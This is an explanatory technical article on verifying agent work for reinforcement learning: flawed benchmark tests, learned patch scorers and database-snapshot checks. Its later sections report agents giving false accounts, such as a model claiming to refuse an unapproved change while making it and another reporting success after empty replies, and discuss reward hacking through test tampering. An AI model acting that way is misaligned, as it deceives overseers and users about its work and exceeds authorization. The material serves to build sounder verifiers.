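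An unfair test that every attempt fails only wastes compute. But if one attempt in eight passes because it happens to give its function the name the test requires, such as `get_annotation`, it gets an advantage of +2.47, and seven equally good patches get −0.35. The policy then learns to guess or remember names. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's release notes.

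In the same article, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know what the remaining failures meant. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

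- Agents with access to the repository ran tests and studied how attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%, which could easily be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. Such tests accept incorrect code, which is probably the more harmful error early in training.

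Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge actual attempts. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), it ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

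The 8.5% and 24% figures are probably both shares of all attempts, which would make the false acceptance and false rejection rates higher than these figures. They add up to 32.5%, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the overall share of wrong verdicts as roughly a third. If the two figures were rates among wrong and among correct attempts, the overall share would lie between them. Datacurve reports 0.3% and 1.1% for its own benchmark. It has an interest in the comparison, and its judge can make mistakes, but its result for SWE-Bench Pro agrees with OpenAI's. Passing is a modest standard even when the verdict is sound, since METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would decline to merge many patches that pass.

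### Removing bad tasks before training

Reviews by five or six engineers per task are too expensive for a training set with many thousands of tasks, so the Qwen team built an agentic judge that assesses each task before any policy attempts it. The judge receives the description, the tests, the repository in its Docker image and, in some versions, the developer's fix. It reads files and runs commands, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt, and whether the tests match the instruction or are stricter or more lenient. Each answer is a vote over several runs.

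Some of the tasks it has to catch are badly flawed. One instruction is just "do-while loop", but the tests also require a bitwise operator. Another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. A third asks for a package to load without an optional library, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so their results don't show whether a patch fixed the problem. In a fourth, the tests require an output message containing a typo.

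The team compared several versions of the judge with human labels. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1, in per cent:

| Judge | Instruction is clear | Tests match instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5 / 92.2 / 93.8 | 73.5 / 76.6 / 75.0 |
| With worked examples | 100 / 85.7 / 92.3 | 78.7 / 78.7 / 78.7 |
| With examples and the developer's fix | 100 / 83.1 / 90.8 | 75.9 / 87.2 / 81.2 |

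Judging whether an instruction is clear is fairly easy, but judging the tests is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code which behaviour they exercise. Even when the judge had the developer's fix, about a quarter of the test suites it approved did not match the instruction. The percentages suggest that the labelled set contained only 77 clear instructions and 47 matching test suites, so small differences between the versions mean little. The examples and the fix also made the judge discard more tasks with clear instructions, which is probably acceptable when the pool of tasks is large.

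An internal Qwen-Turbo model trained with reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro make the size of the gain on that benchmark hard to interpret.

The team also sorted tasks by how often a model solved them, and found that a much larger share of the tasks it never solved were bad. Dropping every task with no successes is an easy but crude filter, because it also removes the tasks that are truly difficult. Filtering tasks this way does not stop an agent from tampering with the tests during an attempt.

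### Training a model to score patches

Even fair tests need a working environment to run the code in, and they return only pass or fail, so a patch with one wrong character gets the same zero as a patch to the wrong file. Several groups have therefore trained models to estimate whether a patch is correct by reading it.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, treat the problem as one of predicting a single word. Their scorer reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, followed by the question whether the assistant resolved the request, and it answers YES or NO. If $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$ are the log probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, the score is

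$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. To train it, they collected more than 400,000 trajectories from two Qwen models and one Claude model and kept about 100,000 usable ones. The fail-to-pass tests supplied the correct answers. The team removed tasks that no attempt had solved, on the grounds that many of them had unfair tests or vague descriptions. The scorer has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

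Most trajectories in this study were too long for earlier scorers, which could process about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). That limit was enough for only 12.5% of the trajectories, while the new scorer's limit of 128,000 tokens was enough for 99.5%.

The team first used the scorer to pick the best of 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of the tasks with a single attempt and 62.0% when the scorer picked the attempt. The larger Qwen3-Coder-Max improved from 67.0% to 74.6%.

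### Why a good picker can be a bad reward

A scorer that is good at choosing among attempts can still fail as a reward for training, contrary to what developers had generally assumed. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers. When used to choose among attempts, scorer A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and scorer B by 4.5. Training with A as the reward led to steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

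A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a policy makes four attempts at a task, two of them correct:

| Attempt | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | +0.92 | 0.95 | +1.12 |
| Correct | 0.90 | +0.81 | 0.20 | −1.28 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | −0.81 | 0.70 | +0.32 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | −0.92 | 0.55 | −0.16 |

Both scorers rank the same correct attempt first, so they are equally good at picking an attempt. But training uses all four scores. With scorer B, training pushes hardest against a correct patch, and one of the wrong patches gets an above-average reward.

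Shum and colleagues propose two measurements to detect the difference. One is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, A has an AUC of 1 and B of 0.5. For the real scorers, the gap was 0.095. The other is the expected calibration error, which measures whether attempts with a score of, say, 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. To calculate it, sort $n$ attempts into bins by score and compare the share that is correct in each bin $B_m$ with the average score there:

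$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Scorer A's error was about a third of Scorer B's. More training data lowered calibration error. A scorer trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000 examples.

The experiment shows that picking ability is not enough, but it can't show which of the two measurements matters, because B was worse on both. B's training data also came from a different mix of models and fewer sources, and had four failures for every success.

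Neither measurement seems quite right for training with advantages, either. Halving every score would ruin a scorer's calibration but leave the advantages unchanged, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over 16,000 attempts at 500 different tasks, whereas training compares only attempts at the same task. A scorer that gave every attempt at a task the same score, equal to the policy's success rate on that task, would be perfectly calibrated and have a respectable AUC, but the policy would learn nothing from it. A better measure would be the AUC within each task, averaged over the tasks where some attempts succeed and some fail.

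### Reading the repository, or comparing patches

SWE-RM judges from the trajectory and never opens the repository. The verifier in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) investigates the repository before it gives a score. It compares the issue with the developer's fix and writes two to four questions, such as where a fix has to take effect or what else it might break. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only tools and reports what it found. The verifier then reads this evidence along with the developer's patch and the patch being judged. Like SWE-RM, it calculates the score from the probabilities of two possible answers.

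In one case, a patch for the plotting library matplotlib solved the problem with a one-line condition, whereas the developer had restructured the code. The patch passed the tests, but an older open-source scorer gave it 0.035. The Dockerless agents confirmed that the change applied to both axes of a plot and preserved the existing colour settings, and the verifier gave the patch 0.996.

On attempts from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless has an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge and 0.67 for the best older scorer tested. Without any questions to investigate, its AUC is still 0.78, so the investigation adds only 0.03.

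Zeng and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with different sources of reward. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Best older scorer | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The Dockerless paper describes its reward as close to running the tests, which is true, but neither reward changed the model very much. With 500 tasks, sampling error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, more than the difference between the first row and the last. The multilingual results are more convincing. The agents that learned from tests also worked in a fully installed environment, while the others worked in a bare one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The older scorer's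 weak result suggests that an AUC of 0.67 is too low to teach a model of this quality anything.

Dockerless still needs a correct fix to compare with, but R4P, the verifier in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), does not. Its input is an issue and four competing patches, with no tests, developer's fix or trajectory. It reasons about the patches and predicts which are correct. Comparing patches helps because models that judge one patch at a time accept too many wrong ones. For example, a patch that handles a missing value can reveal that another doesn't.

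On 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, R4P was right 72.2% of the time. It judged every patch correctly in 41.8% of the groups of four. R4P was then the only reward used to train a 32-billion-parameter model that had simple tools for searching and editing code but no way to run it. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%, even though R4P was wrong on more than a quarter of patches. That rate is low next to the other systems here, partly because the agent couldn't test its own work.

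### Comparing the costs and the errors

| | Tests | SWE-RM | Dockerless | R4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs for each task | Working environment, tests | Trajectory and patch | Repository and a known fix | Issue and several patches |
| Time per patch | About a minute | One output word | About three minutes | Under a second |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | Score from 0 to 1 | Score from 0 to 1 | Correct or not |

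Speed at first seems a strong argument for R4P. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), each training step includes 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, which requires 1,024 test runs. Xu and colleagues found that testing a correct patch took 56 seconds on average, so a single machine would need almost 16 hours to run the tests for one step. Agents' patches can take longer to test because some contain endless loops. In one check during training, 29 of 49 test runs reached the 30-minute limit.

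But the attempts take far longer than the verdicts. In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, an average attempt lasted 2,308 seconds. Dockerless, the slowest of their three reward sources, added 180 seconds, or 7.2% of the total. A faster verdict therefore saves little time for agents that work this long. The larger benefit of a verifier that does not run the code is that nobody has to build an environment. Agents can then train on repositories where automatic construction fails, and on private and old code that has no usable tests.

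But the agent also has to work without that environment. Zeng and colleagues ran four leading models with and without the dependencies installed, and the models' success rates were 3.0 to 13.9 points lower without the dependencies.

Tests and scorers also make different kinds of errors. A test verdict depends on what the program does, and it is wrong when the tests are too strict or cover too little. A scorer can accept an unusual but correct patch, as in the matplotlib case, but persuasive presentation can also mislead it. Jain and colleagues found that scorers of this type rely partly on style and on the agent's own commentary. R4P avoids that problem because it does not take the commentary as input, but its verdict on a patch can depend on the three patches presented alongside it.

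Scorers reduce the need for tests in new tasks, but developers trained all three of these on test results and evaluated them the same way. Dockerless's AUC of 0.81 therefore measures agreement with the tests, including unfair ones. If a scorer rejected good pylint patches for lacking `get_annotation`, those rejections would count as correct. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied training set to average out such errors. That may work for accidental errors, but less well for those that recur across projects, such as tests that depend on the developer's choice of names.

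### Combining tests with a scorer

Tests and models that do not run the code make different errors, so using both should work better than using either alone. Jain and colleagues showed this for picking the best attempt at a task. They trained one model to write ten new tests for each task and another to score trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, the generated tests often could not separate good patches from bad ones. Each method alone levelled off at 42–43% of tasks solved, and the two together reached 51%. Picking a correct attempt whenever the same 26 attempts included one would have solved 64.4%.

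For training, Shum and colleagues simply add the two. If $s$ is the score from SWE-RM, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the patch fails} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

A patch that passes the tests always gets at least as high a reward as one that fails. The score matters most where the tests provide no information. Suppose one of four attempts passes and scores 0.9, a second is correct but fails an unfair test and scores 0.95, and the other two are wrong and score 0.05 each. With tests alone, the second attempt gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the wrong ones. With the combined reward, it gets +0.24 and the wrong ones get −0.78.

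Training with the combined reward brought a 30-billion-parameter model to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the scorer alone, the model improved faster at the beginning but ended less well. A gain of three points on 500 tasks could be partly luck, but the combination also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
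|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated scorer alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The scorer in the last row was trained on 5,000 trajectories and picked the best attempt about as well as the other scorers, but training agents with it gave by far the worst results.

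The addition has a weakness when every attempt fails. Suppose eight patches are all wrong, and seven score 0.02 while one scores 0.05. The difference is probably noise, but dividing by the standard deviation turns it into an advantage of +2.47, the same as the only correct patch in a group of eight would get. With tests alone, the group would have no effect. A developer could limit this by ignoring groups whose scores hardly differ, or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

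*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward mainly on test results wherever running the tests takes few resources, and making the reward only as detailed as the feedback is trustworthy. It also describes a stricter combination, Posterior-GRPO, in which the model's score counts only if the code passes. This removes the problem with groups of failures, and a low score can still reduce the reward for an incorrect patch that passed incomplete tests. But the model's score can't help a correct patch that fails an unfair test, as it sometimes can in the simple sum. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the tests more often pass incorrect patches or fail correct ones, which a developer can find out by having engineers review a sample of passing and failing patches before training.

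## Checking the environment's state after the agent has acted

A cancelled booking has no test suite. It does leave records, though, and a verifier can compare the records from before the attempt with those from after it. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe the procedure in detail. They wrote 224 tasks for agents working in copies of four office services: Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. Each attempt goes through five steps:

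1. Load the environment from a fixed template, so that every attempt starts from the same initial state, and save a snapshot of every table.
2. Let the agent work until it stops.
3. Save a second snapshot.
4. Compute the difference, pairing rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row). A key that appears only in the second snapshot is an addition, and one that appears only in the first is a deletion. A key in both with different contents is an update.
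5. Judge this difference, and ignore how the agent produced it.

The snapshots are easy to get wrong. The simulated help desk in Khurdi's *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) deletes its database when a run ends, so the second snapshot has to be taken before then. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the grading code can query a different database from the one the agent changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) keeps the original connections to prevent this. The first snapshot also has to be out of the agent's reach. *WebHarbor* (2026), a set of 153 replica websites for training and testing web agents, stores it where only the administrator account has access.

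### Five attempts at one cancellation

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel booking B17 and refund $240 to the card that paid for it. The same customer also has booking B42, which should stay as it is. The database has a table of bookings, a table of refunds and a log of every change. For now, assume that the clock stands still and that the system numbers new records the same way in every run. The agent makes five attempts:

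- A cancels B17 and refunds $240 to the card.
- B changes nothing and tells the customer that everything is done.
- C cancels B17 but pays the $240 as a voucher.
- D does the same as A and also cancels B42.
- E gets to A's result by another route. It first marks B17 as "cancellation pending", which adds an entry to the log.

A and E are correct. Now run three verifiers on all five. The first requires the whole final database to equal the one that the reference solution leaves, and the reference solution took A's route. The second reads only the target fields, which are the status of B17 and the amount of its refund. The third uses lists of changes:

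- Required: the status of B17 goes from active to cancelled, and exactly one new refund appears, for $240, to the original card.
- Ignored: the log and any "last updated" field.
- Forbidden: every other change.

| Attempt | Right verdict | Equality | Target fields | Change lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B: claims success, changes nothing | fail | fail | fail | fail |
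| C: refunds to a voucher | fail | fail | pass (wrong) | fail |
| D: also cancels B42 | fail | fail | pass (wrong) | fail |
| E: correct, different log | pass | fail (wrong) | pass | pass |
| False rejections | | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| False acceptances | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Adding the refund's destination to the target fields is an easy way to catch the voucher error. The extra cancellation is harder to catch because a verifier can check every field of B17 without checking B42.

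If these five attempts form a training group, correct verdicts give A and E an advantage of +1.10 and the others −0.73. The equality check gives E −0.45, the same as the attempt that did nothing but claimed otherwise. The target-field check gives C and D +0.45, the same as the correct attempts.

Pysklo and colleagues write the rule for change lists roughly like this, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the snapshots and $A$ is the set of required changes:

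$$\text{Pass} = \text{clean}(\Delta) \cdot \prod_{a \in A} \text{sat}(a, \Delta)$$

Each requirement $a$ names a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and an expected count. The count makes the check fail if the agent pays a refund twice. $\text{sat}(a, \Delta)$ is 1 if the difference $\Delta$ meets the requirement. $\text{clean}(\Delta)$ is 1 if every change either matches a requirement or touches only ignored fields. A graded score based on the share of requirements met is also multiplied by $\text{clean}(\Delta)$, so a single stray deletion reduces it to zero.

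Whoever writes a change list has to foresee every legitimate change. If the airline's system deducts loyalty points on each cancellation and the list omits this, the verifier rejects every correct attempt. Running the reference solution exposes the mistake at once. An equality check avoids the problem because the reference solution triggers the same deduction.

### Side effects

Khurdi provides the best evidence of what verifiers miss when they check only target fields. The experiments covered 2,128 runs by nine models in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulation of customer service and IT support. In one task, the agent should stop if an advisory board has not approved a change to an IT system. The simulation's own verifier checks whether the agent reopened a certain incident and whether the change request still has its old status. Khurdi's verifier compares the whole database and permits only listed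 changes.

Across all the released results for this task, the full comparison found 58 damaging runs. In 37 of them, the agent had changed the request's status, and the simulation's verifier failed every one. In the other 21, the agent had left the status alone but edited something else, such as the request's description or implementation plan, and the verifier passed every one. Some of those edits changed only a work note, and whether that counts as damage is debatable. But training with this verifier would not discourage a policy from making any of the edits it passed.

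Counting records is a simple check, but it misses errors that leave the total unchanged. Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, describe a training environment at Uber that compares the number of records before and after the agent acts. This catches an agent that invents records to satisfy the verifier, but would miss attempt D, which leaves the number of bookings unchanged. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of two imports of 200 customers that differ only in one customer's name. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a working evaluator in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It checks a data-transfer task by comparing five totals, and gives full marks even when every transaction goes to "unknown customer".

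Some side effects don't appear in the agent's commands. *Beyond Approved Actions* tested this with a trigger, a database rule that runs automatically. The agent's command imported customers as requested, and the trigger then altered an unrelated table of music genres. Anyone who read only the command would have approved it, but comparing the tables revealed the extra change. The system makes this comparison before committing the transaction, so it can still undo the command. If the check is used as a reward, whoever writes it also has to decide whether to penalize the agent for a trigger it couldn't have known about.

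A verifier may also have to score how bad a side effect is. In one of Khurdi's runs, the agent reassigned 189 cases that it should have left alone. The severity score was "low" because it depends on which tool the agent used, not how often, and reassigning a case is easy to undo. A pass-or-fail reward avoids having to score severity, but it also treats 189 wrong reassignments the same as one.

Damage was also intermittent, and no model damaged the database on every run of any task. Across 13 model-task pairs that produced damage during development, an average of 80% of runs looked clean. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to look for side effects, and a training run should compare the full state after every attempt.

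### How τ²-Bench compares databases

An equality check needs a reference final state. *τ²-Bench* gets one by replaying the task author's list of correct actions. According to *UniACE* (2026), which repackages these tasks, the sandbox runs these actions and compares the resulting database with the agent's.

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) follows the original τ-bench in this and compares SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the data does. It also gives an example of why matching the actions themselves goes wrong. If the reference action adds 20 units to a tank, an agent that adds 10 twice gets the same result with no matching action, while an agent that adds 20 and then another 10 matches the reference action but overfills the tank.

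Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything else. Their claim seems mistaken, because a fingerprint of the whole database would differ if the agent had cancelled B42.

Besides the database comparison, the τ²-Bench verifier can check for expected tool calls and search the agent's messages for required text. Each task specifies which checks count. According to the UK AI Security Institute, most banking tasks use the database comparison, and the rest check that the agent performed the required actions. The benchmark also has assertions in ordinary language for a model to judge, but no task counts them towards the reward.

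Zhang and colleagues found in their audit that this verifier could not tell some wrong attempts from right ones on 57 of 146 tasks (39%). On 33 of these, it accepted near-misses, and a likely cause is a step that writes nothing to the database, such as a look-up. The other 24 are all airline tasks in which the correct behaviour changes no data.

In the audit, the verifier accepted some wrong attempts but never rejected one that differed harmlessly from the reference. The original τ-bench had other kinds of errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the τ-bench airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, including wrong answer keys, which make an equality check reject correct work. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has added users' fixes to the current version, τ³-Bench. Zhang and colleagues cite that release, so the gaps they found probably remained after the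 fixes.

### Tasks that should change nothing

Those 24 airline tasks illustrate a general problem with this method. Often the right response to a request is to refuse it, or to look something up and report the answer, neither of which changes the database. Comparing databases is still useful because it catches an agent that makes a change anyway. But it can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and explained the refusal from one that ended the conversation immediately. Training on the comparison alone would correctly teach the agent to leave the data alone, but wouldn't teach it to find the reason or tell the customer.

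Read-only tasks are common. In *WebHarbor*, only 35.6% of the 3,518 tasks involve a lasting change to a website's data. For a read-only task, WebHarbor's verifier requires that the data stay the same, and it can also check the facts in the agent's answer and the pages the agent visited.

Running the complete verifier on the untouched initial state is an easy way to find these tasks before training. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 48 business and software tasks, includes this control. The verifier accepted all 48 reference results and none of the untouched initial states. The experimenters also reset each business environment afterwards and checked that the original records were restored, since leftover changes would corrupt the next attempt's first snapshot.

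### Steps that leave no mark

Two snapshots show only the net change. Suppose the agent cancels B42 by mistake, notices, and restores it. The final bookings table is the same as after attempt A, but in the meantime the airline may have sold the seat or emailed the customer. Similarly, restoring a request's old status doesn't supply an authorization the agent never obtained, a point Khurdi makes about the advisory board.

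The database's log of writes can reveal such detours, and the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* checks its snapshots against a log that it protects from tampering. The verifier for the booking task should therefore check the log too. It can fail any attempt whose log contains a write to a booking other than B17, while ignoring the number and order of entries so that attempt E still passes.

Reading a policy or asking a question doesn't change the environment's state. An environment's author can sometimes add a tool that records such a step in the state. In τ²-Bench's banking tasks, for example, the agent has to log identity checks with a tool call. For steps that aren't recorded this way, the verifier needs the trajectory or some other evidence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a reference state in all 507 of its business cases, and adds separate checks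 for requirements that a database can't establish.

### Timestamps and generated identifiers

Without the frozen clock from the example, attempt A would also fail the equality check, because its refund would have a different time from the reference refund. To avoid this, you can freeze the clock or fix a reference date inside the environment, or you can put the affected fields on the ignored list.

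A developer can find those fields by loading the same initial state twice, running the same actions on both copies and comparing the results. When Khurdi did this, only the columns recording the time of day differed, and generated identifiers were identical. Pysklo and colleagues likewise ignore fields such as `updated_at`.

Agents that take different routes to the same result may create records with different identifiers. If the system numbers refunds in order of creation, an agent that creates and deletes a draft first may end up with refund 1002 where the reference has 1001. The verifier should match the refund by its contents (booking, amount and card) and ignore its number. If other tables refer to that number, the verifier should check that they point to the matching refund.

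Comparing files or logs byte for byte is too strict. According to the instructions for building WebHarbor's sites, committing an empty transaction can still alter a database file's internal metadata. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* notes that two change logs can differ even when the final rows match, for example because one run made a redundant update. It therefore sorts each table's rows before hashing them. A hash shows only whether something differs, so it helps to also list the fields that differ, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does after it finds a mismatch.

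A verifier can also ignore too many fields. It can safely ignore when the system saved a calendar event, but not the event's start time, which may be the only thing the agent was asked to set. An agent can also write anything in an ignored field without failing the check.

### Records held by outside services

The customer receives the $240 refund through a bank, whose records the verifier cannot access. The airline's database may show only that the agent requested the refund.

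The usual solution in training is to replace the outside service with a replica whose database the verifier can read. Pysklo and colleagues argue that the replica doesn't have to copy the service's internals, because an agent sees only requests and replies. Let $f$ be the real service, which takes a request $r$ and a state $S$ and returns a new state and a reply. The replica $\hat f$ has to satisfy

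$$f(r, S) = \hat f(r, S)$$

for every state and every request that the tasks use. They built their replicas from public documentation and tested them against the real services.

That condition is adequate for a benchmark but less so for training. A policy that makes thousands of attempts will send requests that no task's author planned for, and the replica may handle those differently. Pysklo and colleagues also leave out internal effects such as caching and notifications, on the grounds that the agent can't see them. Omitting caching hardly matters, but an unwanted notification to 200 customers is a serious side effect, and snapshots that don't include notifications can't show it.

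If the task has to use the real service, the verifier should query it after the attempt instead of trusting the tool's reply in the trajectory. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warns that a tool may report only that it succeeded, leave out fields it stored, or hide side effects.

### Facts missing at judgment time

People who write verifiers can usually see the whole environment, including the policy documents and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. But the verifier runs later and may receive only a conversation and two copies of a database. Zhang and colleagues therefore first list the evidence that will be available when the verifier runs, then base every check on something in that list. If nothing in the list can show whether the agent met a requirement, they declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing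 a substitute.

If the final state won't show a fact the verifier needs, it is often better to save that fact before the agent acts. For example, when a customer wants the cheapest flight, the agent's booking may take the last cheap seat, so a more expensive flight looks like the cheapest in the final state. The verifier therefore needs the prices from the first snapshot. For its import of 200 customers, *Beyond Approved Actions* computes the expected rows from the import records and the initial database before the agent's command runs.

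A missing fact can also make a verifier too strict. In one airline task, the customer asks to use her full free baggage allowance, and the airline's policy gives silver members like her one free bag. A model had written the verifier without seeing the policy, so the verifier used an allowance of zero and rejected a correct booking.

### Why the state outranks the agent's account

If a claim of success is enough to earn the reward, training will reinforce the claim. Changing the database normally requires doing the work.

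Agents do sometimes give false accounts of what they did. In 12 of 16 runs of the advisory-board task, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it was refusing to make the unapproved change and made it anyway. Someone grading only the conversation would have rated those runs as safe. This behavior seems particular to the Llama family, since the other models that caused damage on this task mostly did so openly. In one of Pysklo and colleagues' Box tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong part of the service, got empty replies and reported success.

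Zhang and colleagues describe a cleaner test in a banking task, where the agent has to verify the customer's identity. They took a correct attempt and deleted the tool call that logs the verification, and its result. The conversation still showed the agent asking for identifying details and the customer giving them. One model-written verifier accepted either a database record or such a conversation, so it passed the altered attempt. Another accepted only the record, so it failed the attempt, which matched the benchmark's official verdict.

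Their rule is to judge a requirement by the difference between the two states whenever that difference can settle it, and nothing in the trajectory can overturn the result. They use the trajectory only for requirements that the state can't show. In the booking task, those include whether the customer agreed before the refund, whether the agent read the policy and whether it told the customer the right amount. A trajectory check can therefore fail an attempt that passed the state check, but it can't pass one that failed.

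Ignoring the trajectory entirely is also a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that when they rewarded a support agent only for outcomes, it misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. They don't explain how they counted, so the figure is only a rough guide. To address the problem, they also compare the factual claims in the agent's replies with what its tools returned.

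The banking task shows a limit of this rule. State is better evidence than the agent's words because the environment produces it. But if the logging tool accepts whatever the agent enters, the verification record is only another claim by the agent, and a policy could learn to log the verification without comparing the details. The record is trustworthy only if the tool compares the details itself or the verifier also reads the conversation.

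### WebHarbor's two verdicts

*WebHarbor* runs each attempt in its own copy of a website. Afterwards, it saves the site's access log and snapshots of the database from before and after the attempt where the agent can't alter them. For each task, human reviewers write a program that computes the exact difference between the two snapshots. An attempt passes only if the agent made the requested additions, updates and deletions and changed no unrelated tables, rows or fields. The program takes about four seconds on average and determines the official result.

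An agentic judge, a model that gathers its own evidence with tools, then examines the same attempt. It receives the trajectory, the screenshots and a rubric that the agent never saw, and it can inspect both databases, the website's code and the verifier. It labels the attempt as a success, a failure or a broken task. It can call a task broken only if a specific defect in the environment makes the task impossible. The judge also flags any disagreement with the verifier, but it can't change the official verdict. If the judge crashes or returns unreadable output, the verifier's result stands.

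This separation keeps the official verdict reproducible and still produces a list of suspicious cases. If the judge reports a broken task, someone has to fix the website or remove the task, and until then the official verdict may still be a failure.

The WebHarbor team also used disagreement to choose its test set. It ran five models on the candidate tasks, kept only tasks where the verifier and the judge agreed on most runs, and took at most two per website. That left 306 tasks. These are some of the results, in per cent:

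| Agent | Verifier passes | Judge passes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, browser tools | 86.7 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5, coding harness | 79.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, browser tools | 36.8 | 43.4 | 92.5 |
| Starting model, 4 billion parameters | 29.1 | 35.5 | 90.6 |
| The same model after training in WebHarbor | 30.0 | 41.5 | 87.0 |

The high agreement is weaker evidence of the test set's reliability than the team takes it to be, because the team had already removed the tasks with frequent disagreement and the judge can read the verifier's verdict before giving its own. Agreement is also high by chance when nearly every attempt passes. For GPT-6-Astra, the percentages correspond to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4.

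The judge passed more attempts than the verifier did for every agent tested. Either the verifier rejects valid solutions or the judge misses faults, and people would need to review a sample of the disputed attempts to find out which.

When the team trained its own agent, it only logged the state verifier's results and didn't use them as the reward. To allow a fair comparison with an earlier system, it kept that system's reward, a verdict from GPT-4.1 based on the agent's final answer, its actions and three recent screenshots. Training raised the agent's pass rate on the 306 tasks by 6.0 points according to the agentic judge, but by only 0.9 points according to the verifier. With so few tasks, both changes could be due to chance, but we would also expect this pattern when the reward is based on how an attempt looks and not on what is in the database.

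The agent improved from 60.2% to 81.2% on one benchmark of live websites, where models also do the judging, but only from 26.1% to 28.8% on WebArena, which checks results with programs. The tasks also differ, since the live ones mostly involve looking things up, so these results can't show how much of the gap comes from the judges. Retraining the same agent with the state verifier as its reward would be a much better test.

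## Allowing for flaky tests, live websites and obstacles outside the agent's control

An agent can do a task correctly and still get no reward because a test failed by chance, a timing measurement was slow, or a shop's website required a password that nobody had supplied. These problems can be in the check or in the environment, and the two kinds need different remedies.

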